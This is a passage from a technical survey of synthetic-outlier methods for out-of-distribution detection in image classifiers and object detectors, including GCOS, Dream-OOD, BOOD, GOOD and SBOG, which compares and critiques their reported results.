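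On video, the results were mixed, and both methods detected unfamiliar objects poorly. With driving scenes as ID data, the flow accepted 76.7% of unfamiliar objects, compared with 79.8% for STUD, an earlier method that takes outliers from other video frames. With YouTube videos as ID data, the flow accepted 83.1% and STUD 81.1%, although the flow had a higher AUROC.

### Outliers in directions where the data hardly vary

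Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, choose the direction and the distance of each outlier separately. Their method, GCOS, applies principal component analysis to the features of each class. This finds perpendicular directions $v_i$ and the variance $\lambda_i$ of the features along each. GCOS sets aside the directions that together account for 90% of the variance and makes outliers along the others:

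$$z = \hat\mu_k \pm \alpha v$$

The geometric constraint requires $v$ to be a direction in which the class's features hardly vary, on the assumption that a step in such a direction leaves the surface near which the real features lie.

To choose the distance $\alpha$, GCOS borrows from conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from the scores of held-out examples. If a new example comes from the same distribution, it exceeds the 95th percentile of those scores about 5% of the time. GCOS scores a vector by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

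$$S(z) = \sum_i \frac{\bigl((z-\hat\mu_k)^T v_i\bigr)^2}{\lambda_i + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. It computes the 95th and 99th percentiles on held-out images of the class, finds the two values of $\alpha$ that give those scores, and samples $\alpha$ between them. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply, as Karzanov and Detyniecki acknowledge, because the held-out images influence a network that is still training. The percentiles are only a way of choosing outliers that are neither too easy nor too hard.

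Suppose a two-dimensional Gaussian class has a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.1 along the other. The percentiles correspond to 2.45 and 3.03 standard deviations, so GCOS places its outliers along the narrow axis only 0.25 to 0.30 units from the centre. VOS could place an outlier 13 units from the centre along the long axis.

In 128 dimensions, the percentiles for a Gaussian class correspond to 12.5 and 13.0 standard deviations along a single direction. A real feature can be that far from the mean in total, but its distance is spread over all 128 directions and almost never exceeds 4 standard deviations in any one of them. A GCOS outlier therefore has an ordinary overall distance but an extreme direction, while a VOS outlier is roughly the reverse.

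GCOS then trains on a loss that requires the energy of an outlier to exceed that of a real feature by a margin. (The paper prints this energy without its minus sign, which would reward confident outliers, but it measures detection with the energy as defined above.) GCOS picks the sign of each step at random, so it has the same limit as VOS, because a linear last layer cannot give both $\hat\mu_k + \alpha v$ and $\hat\mu_k - \alpha v$ a higher energy than the mean. The loss may therefore work mainly by making the last layer insensitive to directions in which the training data hardly vary.

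### Near-OOD results for GCOS

Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that earlier work relied too much on far-OOD tests, and built four near-OOD tests. The ID data were digits in fixed colours, ten dog breeds, undamaged industrial products, and retinal photographs showing five grades of diabetic eye disease. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with energy as the score.

| OOD data | No outliers | VOS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, mean of five runs |
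| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits in swapped colours | 85.6 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 92.9 |
| Five other dog breeds | 88.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 97.4 |
| Defective products | 94.9 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Other eye diseases | 69.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |

GCOS had the highest average in the main comparison, 93.5% against 86.2% for VOS. Its average over five runs was 91.4%, and on digits and dogs it fell below the result from the single VOS run. The paper gives no repeated runs for the competing methods, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In two of the tests, the OOD images still show trained classes, such as a red 3 or a cracked bottle. Only the dog and eye disease tests use unfamiliar classes.

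The dog test also appears to be very small. The reported FPR95 was 0% for GCOS and 5% for VOS. All the figures for these two methods and for the network without outliers are multiples of 5%, which suggests that their evaluation used only 20 of the 856 available OOD images. GCOS and VOS would then differ by a single image. Over five runs, GCOS averaged 24%, compared with the reported 0%.

Small classes also weaken the method itself. The digit experiments held out about a tenth of the training images for calibration, and holding out the same share of the dog images would leave roughly 14 per breed. Fourteen vectors span at most 13 of the 128 dimensions, so the estimated variance is zero in most directions, and the score in those directions depends on the constant $\epsilon$.

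With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the standard near-OOD pair, GCOS had an AUROC of 82.5%, compared with 87.1% for Gaussian outliers. Combining GCOS outliers with the VOS loss gave 83.6%, so most of the shortfall came from the outliers. With the datasets swapped, Gaussian outliers gave 76.5%, GCOS 72.5% and the combination 76.1%. On 100 ImageNet classes with far-OOD data, GCOS and VOS were almost equal, at 94.3% and 94.1%.

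As an extension, Karzanov and Detyniecki replaced the energy threshold with a conformal test on the finished network, using new held-out images. This test can control the share of ID images wrongly rejected, but it doesn't guarantee how many OOD images are caught. On the dogs, two versions of the method fell to an AUROC of 50.0% and the main version to 2.4%. The researchers suspect that the calibration sets were too small. That would explain the 50.0%, because coarse scores produce ties. But an AUROC of 2.4% means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed, which looks more like a score with the wrong sign.

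## Making outlier images with pretrained diffusion models

GCOS and the other feature-space samplers pass their outliers straight to a classifier's last layer, so they cannot train the earlier layers. Decoding the outliers into images removes that restriction, and a public text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion can serve as the decoder. Stable Diffusion, trained on about 5 billion captioned images from the web, turns a prompt into a detailed 512-by-512-pixel picture. The GANs and autoencoders in earlier methods learned only from the classifier's training set and produced much cruder samples.

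A pretrained generator also changes the training procedure. Researchers usually generate one fixed set of images and then train the classifier on it, rather than alternating updates to the generator and classifier as in joint training. This avoids the cycles and collapses of GAN training, and people can inspect the images before using them. But the outliers no longer adapt to the classifier's mistakes. Once the classifier rejects the whole set, further training on it does little to improve the classifier, even if it is still confident on other outliers.

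### Dream-OOD

A prompt can ask for a hen, but it is hard to describe in words a picture that lies just outside the range of hens. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, avoid the problem by changing the vector that stands for the word. Their method, Dream-OOD, uses the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, which comes from CLIP and maps a class name $y$ to a vector $\mathcal{T}(y)$. It has four stages:

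1. Train an image encoder on the ID data so that each image's feature vector $z$, scaled to length 1, points towards the vector of its class name. The text encoder stays fixed, and the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{\exp(\mathcal{T}(y)^T z/t)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathcal{T}(y_j)^T z/t)}\right]$$

with a temperature $t$ of 0.1.

2. Sample unlikely vectors as NPOS does, by adding Gaussian noise to features in sparse regions.

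3. Rescale the chosen vector to the length of $\mathcal{T}(y)$, put it into the prompt in place of the class name's vector, and let Stable Diffusion generate a picture.

4. Train a classifier on the ID images and the generated pictures, using cross-entropy plus the energy loss from VOS.

The first stage places images and class names in the same space, so that the diffusion model can decode a vector derived from a photograph. If the vectors for "hen" and "quail" have length 1 and a photograph has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with them, the two logits are 8 and 6. With only these two classes, the probability that the photograph shows a hen would be 0.88.

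Du and colleagues illustrate the sampling with the class "hen" from ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes that also includes quail and several other birds. Most hen photographs should have similar features. A photograph of a hen's head behind wire might have features unlike the rest, and Dream-OOD would then choose it as a starting point. The noise moves the photograph's vector in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to the direction of any particular class. The decoded picture could show a distorted bird or an object that has little to do with birds. Dream-OOD makes 1,000 pictures from each class, or 100,000 in total.

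It is unclear how far the noise moves the vector. The best noise variance on ImageNet-100 is given as 0.03 per coordinate. With 768 coordinates, the noise would have a length of about 4.8, against 1 for the feature. The result would point 78° away from the hen photograph and keep almost nothing of it. If 0.03 is instead the standard deviation, the noise has a length of 0.83 and the angle is about 40°. That fits the published pictures better, since they drift away from their class gradually as the setting rises. At a setting of 0.2, the pictures became far-OOD and helped the classifier less.

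The same method can make extra ID images. Du and colleagues chose starting points in dense regions, set the noise to 0.01 and labelled the generated images with their original class. Training on these images raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 87.3% to 88.5%. A threefold change in the noise setting and a different choice of starting points make the method produce outliers instead.

### Dream-OOD's results

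Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a mid-sized image classifier, on ImageNet-100 and on CIFAR-100. The OOD data for ImageNet-100 were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and a set of textures. For CIFAR-100, they were house numbers (SVHN), textures and three sets of scenes. The table gives averages as percentages.

| Method | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
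| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, no outliers | 48.7 | 89.5 | 80.2 | 77.1 |
| ReAct, no outliers | 41.2 | 91.6 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| Joint GAN | 85.4 | 67.0 | 87.4 | 69.2 |
| VOS | 49.0 | 90.0 | 74.0 | 79.5 |
| NPOS | 44.0 | 89.0 | 46.7 | 85.9 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8 | 92.0 | 40.3 | 90.2 |

Dream-OOD had the best averages on both ID datasets, but its margin on ImageNet-100 was small. ReAct, which cuts off unusually large activations in an ordinary trained network, came within 2.4 points of Dream-OOD's FPR95 and 0.4 points of its AUROC there. The paper reports a 19.8-point improvement on Places over "the best baseline NPOS", which accepted 59.7% of the images. But ReAct accepted 45.1%, so the improvement over the best baseline was 5.2 points.

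Dream-OOD also did much worse than NPOS on two test sets, which the averages don't show. With ImageNet-100 as ID data, Dream-OOD accepted 54.0% of the textures and NPOS 9.0%. With CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD accepted 58.8% of the house numbers and NPOS 11.1%. Du and colleagues argue that pixels carry detail about unknown objects that feature vectors lack. That may be true for scenes, where Dream-OOD did better, but the extra detail was not enough for it to match NPOS on textures or house numbers.

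### BOOD and the nearest decision boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, object that a vector from a sparse region need not lie near a decision boundary, the border at which the classifier's preferred class changes. Their method keeps Dream-OOD's first and last stages and replaces the sampler:

1. Take the feature $z$ of each ID image with label $y$ and move it in the direction that raises the classification loss $\ell$:

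$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_z\,\ell(f(z), y)\bigr)$$

Each step adds or subtracts $\alpha = 0.015$ in every coordinate. The step count is the number of steps until the predicted class changes, up to 100.

2. Keep the 5% of features with the smallest counts.

3. Move each of these across the boundary in the same way, then take two more steps.

4. Put the resulting vector into the prompt and decode it with Stable Diffusion.

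Suppose features have two coordinates, the vector for "hen" is (1, 0) and the vector for "quail" is (0, 1), and the larger coordinate decides the class. A typical hen photograph has the feature (0.96, 0.28), and a photograph of a small brown hen in long grass has (0.80, 0.60). Each step lowers the first coordinate by 0.015 and raises the second by the same amount. The typical hen is classified as a quail after 23 steps and the brown hen after 7, so BOOD selects the brown hen. Its feature crosses the boundary at (0.695, 0.705), and two more steps take it to (0.665, 0.735), which Stable Diffusion decodes into an image of something between a hen and a quail.

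Dream-OOD might never choose the brown hen, because many similar photographs could surround it. It would favour the hen behind wire, even if no other class were close, and would then move that photograph's feature in a random direction. BOOD always moves a feature towards a competing class. If it moved the feature too far, the resulting image would show an ordinary quail, which is ID. Liao and colleagues tried zero to five extra steps and found that two worked best.

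They also generated 100,000 images, but from far fewer vectors than Dream-OOD, whose 2.9 GB of stored vectors corresponds to about a million. The 7.32 MB they report for stored vectors is the size of 2,500 vectors with 768 coordinates each, and 2,500 is five per cent of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images. Each vector must then have produced about 40 images, which differ because Stable Diffusion starts each one from different random noise.

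On CIFAR-100, BOOD lowered the average FPR95 from Dream-OOD's 40.3% to 10.7% and raised AUROC from 90.2% to 97.4%. With the same network and OOD tests, the classifier trained with BOOD accepted 5.4% of the house numbers, compared with 58.8% for Dream-OOD. On ImageNet-100, FPR95 fell only from 38.8% to 35.4%, AUROC rose from 92.0% to 92.4%, and FPR95 on SUN was slightly higher than Dream-OOD's. The paper's abstract gives only the CIFAR-100 figures. The idea of crossing a class boundary doesn't explain why FPR95 fell about nine times as much on CIFAR-100 as on ImageNet-100.

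Liao and colleagues tested the parts of the sampler separately on CIFAR-100. When they moved randomly chosen features to the boundary instead of the features closest to it, FPR95 was 44.3%, worse than Dream-OOD's. Both versions end at a class boundary, so the difference must come from where on the boundary they end or from the greater distance the random features move, which may produce vectors that Stable Diffusion decodes badly.

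When they decoded the selected features without moving them, AUROC fell to 7.8%. The pictures presumably showed ordinary members of the ID classes, and a classifier trained to reject them ranked real ID images as more out-of-distribution than almost all the OOD images. The result also suggests that the classifier had not simply learned to tell Stable Diffusion's pictures from photographs. If it had, it should have scored real ID and real OOD photographs about the same, and AUROC should have been closer to 50%.

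### GOOD and guidance from the classifier

Dream-OOD and BOOD both choose a vector and have the diffusion model generate an image from it. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small change to this vector can alter the image unpredictably, making it unrelated to the class or leaving it a normal member of it. *GOOD* steers the generation process using gradients from a classifier already trained on the ID data, and leaves the prompt unchanged.

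At each denoising step $t$, the diffusion model has a noisy image $x_t$ and a prediction $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise in it, from which it can estimate the finished picture:

$$x_{0|t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the variance that comes from the image rather than noise. If $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, a pixel value of 0.9 with predicted noise of 0.5 gives an estimate of (0.9 − 0.87 × 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.93.

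GOOD runs the classifier on this estimate and computes an OOD score $G$. It then adds two corrections to the ordinary denoising step:

$$x_{t-1} = \text{ordinary step} + \frac{\rho_t\,\nabla_{x_t}G(x_{0|t})}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\mu_t\,\nabla_{x_{0|t}}G(x_{0|t})$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the noise schedule's factor for a single step. The $\rho_t$ term works out how the noisy image should change, which means passing the gradient back through the diffusion model as well as the classifier. The $\mu_t$ term adjusts the estimated picture directly. Both strengths increase as the picture becomes clearer.

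Gao and colleagues used two scores, the energy of the classifier's logits and the distance from the picture's features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour among the ID features, as in NPOS. Generation starts from a prompt that names an ID class, which keeps the result fairly close to that class. For "hen", the pictures still looked broadly like hens, but the comb, feathers or claws became distorted or abstract. One would expect this from the energy gradient, which mostly lowers the logit of the most probable class and so alters the parts of the picture that support it.

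The classifier therefore influences the generator again, but it stays fixed while GOOD makes the images, and its later training on them does not lead to new ones. Like Lee and colleagues' joint GAN, the guidance has the weakness of moving images towards regions that the classifier already treats as foreign. An image that already has a high energy adds little to the energy loss. Gao and colleagues countered this by mixing guidance strengths. They used 25 combinations of $\rho$ and $\mu$ with the energy score, which gave 12,500 images, and seven settings with the distance score, which gave 10,500. The weakest settings left images close to the ID data, where the classifier had more to learn.

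On ImageNet-100, with the same OOD tests as Dream-OOD, GOOD reached an FPR95 of 17.7% and an AUROC of 96.3%. Dream-OOD had 38.8% and 92.0%, and BOOD 35.4% and 92.4%. Much of this lead comes from a new detection score and not from the images:

| Version on ImageNet-100 | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No outliers, energy score | 48.7 | 89.5 |
| Energy guidance only, energy score | 32.2 | 92.3 |
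| Distance guidance only, energy score | 32.9 | 92.0 |
| Both kinds of image, energy score | 30.8 | 92.8 |
| Both kinds of image, combined score | 17.7 | 96.3 |

The combined score is a weighted mean of energy and nearest-neighbour distance. The weight on distance is $1 - \exp(-a\,KL)$, where $KL$ is the divergence between the distribution of distances in the test set and that in held-out ID data. A system that judges images one at a time has no such test set, and in one that receives large batches, the decision about an image would depend on the other images in its batch. The combined score could also have improved the other methods' results, so the fair comparison with Dream-OOD and BOOD uses the energy score alone. On that score, GOOD's FPR95 is 4.5 points lower than BOOD's, with less than a quarter as many images.

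For CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues shrank each estimate with a smooth operation so that gradients from a classifier of 32 by 32 images could reach the larger picture. The 512-pixel model gave an FPR95 of 25.7% and an AUROC of 93.3%, and a 128-pixel model gave 19.5% and 94.7%. They attribute the improvement to losing less information in resizing. They compared these results with Dream-OOD's FPR95 of 40.3%, but the two methods had different starting points. Without any outliers, their own network had an FPR95 of 48.3%, while the energy baseline in Du and colleagues' table had 80.2%. FPR95 therefore fell by about 29 points for GOOD with the 128-pixel model and by about 40 for Dream-OOD. Gao and colleagues' table omits BOOD, whose published FPR95 of 10.7% is better than that of either version of GOOD.

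### Sampling by transport cost

Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, return to choosing vectors, but with a different measure of how foreign a vector is. Optimal transport asks how cheaply one distribution of mass can be moved to match another, and its Sinkhorn version adds a charge that discourages the plan from relying on a few sources. Their method, Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation (SBOG), applies this to a single vector $z$ and the $n$ ID features $z_i$. Given a cost $d$ of moving mass between two vectors, it defines

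$$E(z) = -\varepsilon\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-d(z,z_i)/\varepsilon}\right)$$

This is the lowest sum of transport cost and penalty at which the ID features can supply $z$ with mass. (It is unrelated to the energy of a classifier's logits.) With two ID features at costs of 0.1 and 1.0 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the value is 0.37. It approaches 0.1, the cost from the nearest feature, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and 0.55, the average cost, as $\varepsilon$ grows. The measure therefore uses all the ID features and weights nearer ones more heavily, whereas NPOS and Dream-OOD use only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour.

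The sampler then works as follows:

1. Compute $E$ for every ID feature and keep those with the highest values as starting points.
2. Draw several candidates around a starting point by adding Gaussian noise.
3. Discard any candidate whose $E$ is below a threshold or whose cosine with its own class vector is too low.
4. Decode the remaining candidate with the highest $E$ in Stable Diffusion.

Step 2 still perturbs known features at random, although Sun and Liu present the method as structured generation, in contrast to simple perturbation. SBOG adds a smoother rule for choosing among the perturbed features and a check on their meaning. The rule is only partly new. Sun and Liu acknowledge that if the cost is squared distance, $E$ ranks vectors exactly as a Gaussian kernel density estimate does, which is an old way of finding sparse regions.

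On ImageNet-100, SBOG had an FPR95 of 15.3% and an AUROC of 96.9%, the best published averages among these four methods. On CIFAR-100 it had 12.4% and 97.2%, slightly behind BOOD's published 10.7% and 97.4%. Sun and Liu leave BOOD and GOOD out of their ranking because neither has public official code. For GOOD on CIFAR-100, they quote the larger model's FPR95 of 25.7% instead of the smaller model's 19.5%. A variant that trains the image encoder to tolerate small shifts in its inputs lowered FPR95 by 0.6 points on ImageNet-100 but raised it by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100, although the paper describes the variant's benefit as consistent.

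The image experiments provide less evidence about whether transport cost explains these results. When Sun and Liu replaced it with a nearest-neighbour or kernel-density rule, the chosen vectors were less diverse and fewer passed the check on meaning, but these measures describe the vectors rather than detection performance. In a more direct test, on anomalies in sensor readings and other time series, the researchers changed only the rule for making negative examples in an existing detector. The average F1 score, which balances missed anomalies against false alarms, was 0.43 with SBOG and 0.39 with either alternative, though the nearest-neighbour rule had a higher area under the precision-recall curve on one of the five datasets.

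SBOG's check on meaning also conflicts with BOOD's rule. For the brown hen, SBOG would accept only a vector that still points towards "hen", while BOOD requires one that the classifier no longer classifies as a hen. Yet the reported results for the two methods on CIFAR-100 are nearly the same. Either both regions provide useful outliers, or the exact position matters less than the two rules imply.

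### Scenes that are easy to reject and scenes that are not

The CIFAR-100 results have a pattern that the averages don't show. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, using the 128-pixel version of GOOD and the basic version of SBOG.

| OOD data | NPOS | Dream-OOD | BOOD | GOOD | SBOG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 11.1 | 58.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Textures | 35.2 | 46.6 | 5.1 | 29.8 | 5.7 |
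| Scenes, LSUN | 56.3 | 24.3 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Scenes, iSUN | 51.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scenes, Places365 | 79.1 | 70.9 | 40.6 | 54.9 | 47.5 |

iSUN and Places365 both consist of photographs of places, yet the four diffusion methods rejected almost every iSUN image and accepted 41% to 71% of Places365. CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, road and castle, so some images from Places365 may really belong to the ID classes, but the same should be true of iSUN. NPOS, which generates no images, had a much smaller gap.

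Resizing artifacts, which cast doubt on Lee and colleagues' LSUN results, could also explain the results here, because the researchers had to shrink Stable Diffusion's images before training a CIFAR-100 classifier on them. A classifier that learned to reject traces of shrinking would do well on any test set with similar traces. BOOD's failed experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because its images were shrunk in the same way and the classifier still ranked OOD images as more familiar than ID ones. Testing each method on iSUN images shrunk in several ways would show how much the results depend on resizing artifacts.

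### Unknown objects in street scenes

An object detector in a car has a harder task than a classifier because it must first find the unfamiliar object. Detectors learn to treat everything without a label as background, and a method such as VOS only evaluates boxes the detector has already drawn. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) paint unknown objects into street photographs and train the detector to find them too.

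The researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90, including household items and animals. They then used a version of Stable Diffusion that fills in part of an existing image to replace some cars and other known objects with items from the list, or to put the items on empty road. They applied this method to NuImages, a set of driving photographs, and produced 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 synthetic outliers. Finally, they fine-tuned a detector with one extra class for the outliers, much like the reject class of Vernekar and colleagues but with bounding boxes as well as labels.

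Stable Diffusion sometimes left the area empty or replaced a car with another car instead of generating the requested object. The researchers therefore used Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a written description, to search each altered area for both the requested object and the original one. They removed the label if it found nothing and restored the original photograph if it found the original kind of object. They restored 1,307 cars this way, which raised the detector's average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

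Average precision measures how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are false, averaged over looser and stricter limits on how well a box must fit. It replaces AUROC and FPR95, which need separate sets of ID and OOD images. For three sets of real road images, the table gives average precision and, after the slash, the percentage of unknown objects found.

| Training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
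| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outliers | 11.3 / 25.5 | 2.4 / 60.9 | 5.4 / 28.7 |
| VOS | 1.4 / 2.9 | 2.2 / 39.8 | 2.1 / 17.3 |
| Painted outliers | 47.6 / 85.2 | 25.2 / 57.3 | 29.8 / 64.6 |

The detector trained without outliers found slightly more objects on RoadAnomaly, but it drew 6,772 false boxes, compared with 1,222 after training with painted outliers. The comparison with VOS is weaker evidence than it appears, because VOS was not designed to find objects that a detector overlooks. Grounding DINO, used with written prompts and no special training, is a stronger competitor. Its average precision was 48.5% on RoadObstacle and 22.7% on both RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes, another street test. The best painted-outlier detectors reached 57.6% on RoadObstacle, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on Fishyscapes, although the RoadObstacle figure comes from a different detector than the other two.

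The benefit of adding more outliers shrank quickly. Average precision on RoadObstacle was 46.4% with a quarter of the outliers and 48.7% with the full set. The gain from painting seems to depend more on correct labels and boxes than on the number of objects.

### What the pretrained model already knows

Du and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as needing "only the in-distribution (ID) data and classes". The user supplies nothing else, but Stable Diffusion learned from billions of web images, which surely included the subjects that the tests count as unknown (plants, bedrooms, textures and house numbers). The image encoder also learns to match text vectors from CLIP, which learned from captioned images. One could therefore say that these methods train indirectly on real outliers.

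The objection does not make the detection results false, since a picture of a fern is outside the 100 chosen classes whatever data another model was trained on. Someone who wants a better detector can download Stable Diffusion and benefit from its training data. But it is hard to say where the improvement comes from, because VOS, NPOS and the joint GAN did not have the benefit of that data in these comparisons.

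An experiment by Du and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the generator from that of the sampler, though they did not design it for this purpose. They made the same number of pictures with simpler ways of choosing the vector:

| Source of the pictures | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pictures, energy score | 80.2 | 77.1 | 89.5 |
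| Names of classes outside the ID set | 49.9 | 85.9 | 87.8 |
| Class vector plus random noise | 45.3 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Class vector plus trained noise | 48.1 | 87.7 | 91.5 |
| Mean of two class vectors | 43.4 | 87.1 | 90.8 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

On CIFAR-100, prompting with other class names gave 30 of the 40 points by which Dream-OOD improved FPR95, and averaging two class vectors gave 37. Most of the gain on that dataset therefore required a large image generator but not Dream-OOD's sampler. On ImageNet-100, however, prompting with other class names gave a lower AUROC than training without outliers. Generating images of other objects was not enough there, and the choice of vector mattered, though the whole gain was only 2.5 points.

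The classifier can also be pretrained. Tao and colleagues used a pretrained CLIP model when they reported an average FPR95 of 5.8% for NPOS on 100 ImageNet classes. In Du and colleagues' comparison, NPOS had 44.0% with a ResNet-34 and the same kinds of OOD data. The class lists and training differ, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it is larger than any difference between samplers on ImageNet-100 in this literature, and 5.8% is well below SBOG's best result. If a table compares a method that uses a pretrained generator with one that uses no pretrained model, the results mainly reflect which method had access to outside data.

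None of the papers addresses the objection directly, but several contain evidence about it. Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may do worse on data far from the diffusion model's training distribution. Gao and colleagues also attribute the weak results on textures to the training distribution, because they think Stable Diffusion has trouble imitating textures. Both remarks imply that detection improves when the generator's training data covers the subject well, so success on everyday photographs is poor evidence that these methods will work on X-ray images or factory parts.

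Ilyas and colleagues come closest to testing whether it helps to paint the same objects that appear in the test images. Twenty of their 90 painted objects also appeared there. With one detector, removing those 20 and retraining lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points, while removing 20 objects that did not appear in the test images lowered it by less than a point. With Grounding DINO, precision on LostAndFound fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the 20 overlapping objects and to 25.1% without the 20 non-overlapping ones. Painting objects from the test images therefore brought little extra benefit.

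But the experiment removed those objects only from the painted images. Both kinds of detector had already learned from large collections of labelled photographs. One of these collections was COCO, whose 80 classes include sheep, which also appear in RoadAnomaly. A detector that has already learned to detect sheep needs to learn only that they now count as unknown.

A cleaner test would be to train a diffusion model on the ID images alone and apply the same sampler. If detection stayed about as good, the good results would be due to the sampler. Running NPOS and the simple energy score on a classifier that starts from CLIP's weights would also help, because every method would then benefit from training on a similar range of images.

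## Learning from generated samples that are not really out of distribution

The methods described so far label every generated sample as an outlier, but some samples show ordinary members of the trained classes. Stable Diffusion sometimes painted a new car where Ilyas and colleagues had asked for another object, and an ideal version of Lee and colleagues' GAN can produce only copies of ID images. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem mistaken OOD generation. In its example, generated images of horses serve as outliers for a classifier that has a horse class. Training on these images makes the classifier less confident when it classifies real horses.

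### How much confidence the copies cost

On a real image of a horse, cross-entropy raises the "horse" logit in proportion to $1 - P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of "horse". On a generated copy, the confidence loss lowers the same logit in proportion to $\beta(P - 1/K)$. If the network can't tell copies from originals, training settles where the two effects cancel. With ten classes ($K = 10$), $\beta = 1$ and a generator that reproduces the ID distribution exactly, they cancel when $1 - P = P - 0.1$, so confidence on ID data cannot rise above 0.55. The formula for the ideal classifier gives the same value.

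Usually only a share $c$ of the samples are copies. If they follow the ID distribution, the other samples lie elsewhere and every label is certain, the ideal confidence on ID data is

$$P = \frac{1 + \beta c/K}{1 + \beta c}$$

For ten classes this gives:

| Share of copies | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
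| 25% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, note that even outliers taken from the classification task itself would lower only the classifier's confidence. A reject class, however, has an ideal probability of $\beta c/(1+\beta c)$ on ID data, so the classifier rejects every ID image once $\beta c$ exceeds 1.

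Lower confidence on ID images doesn't necessarily harm detection. With half the samples copied and $\beta = 1$, ID images get a confidence of 0.70 and OOD images in the region the generator covers get 0.10, so a threshold still separates them. Detection suffers on OOD images that the generator doesn't cover. If the network gives one of these images a confidence of 0.80, that image ranks above every ID image.

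Copies do more damage to detection when they are concentrated in one class. Suppose 25% of the generated samples are copies and all of them show horses, one of ten equally common classes. At $\beta = 1$, confidence falls to 0.36 on horses and stays at 1.00 on the other nine classes. Because horses make up 10% of the data, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must accept some horses, so it can be no higher than 0.36. Yet the mean ID confidence is 0.94, compared with 0.82 if the same number of copies were spread evenly across the classes.

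Zheng and colleagues mixed real ID images into a set of real outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier to measure the effect on detection. FPR95 rose from 35.7% with clean outliers to 64.2% when three quarters of the set were ID images. If the ID images replaced outliers, part of the rise may come from having fewer outliers. In the group's other tests, an ordinary network of the same design, trained without outliers, had an FPR95 of 78.4% with confidence as the score and 71.3% with the largest logit. Even the set with three quarters ID images may therefore have been better than no outliers.

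Training on such samples can make a detector worse than chance. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on pictures from a diffusion model whose own training on the ID images had been stopped early, so that its pictures resembled them imperfectly. With one CIFAR-10 class at a time as ID data, the detector had an AUROC of 29.5%, far below chance. BOOD's detector failed in a similar way when it was trained on pictures decoded from ID features that had not been moved.

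### An auxiliary task built in latent space

Zheng and colleagues doubt that any rule for selecting samples can remove all the mistakes. Their method, Auxiliary Task-based OOD Learning (ATOL), builds a second detection problem entirely from generated images. One part of these images plays the role of ID data and the other the role of OOD data, whatever they look like. ATOL then trains the classifier to give the auxiliary ID images the same features as real ID images. It has five steps:

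1. Take a GAN generator $G$ and adjust it so that distances between latent vectors correlate with distances between the images made from them. For a random pair of vectors, let $d_z$ be their distance minus the average distance, and let $d_x$ be the same quantity for their images. The loss is

$$\ell_{reg} = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_z\,d_x]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d_z^2]\;\mathbb{E}[d_x^2]}}$$

(The paper prints the denominator without the squares, which would make it zero.)

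2. Place one narrow Gaussian per class in the latent space, and write $M(z)$ for the density of the mixture. In the CIFAR experiments, each coordinate of a Gaussian's mean is 5 or −5, chosen at random. Draw vectors from the mixture, keep those with $M(z) > \tau$, and decode them. These are the auxiliary ID images, and each takes the class label of its Gaussian.

3. Draw vectors from a uniform distribution over a cube, keep those with $M(z) \le \tau$, and decode them. These are the auxiliary OOD images.

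4. Train the classifier on real and auxiliary images together, with the loss

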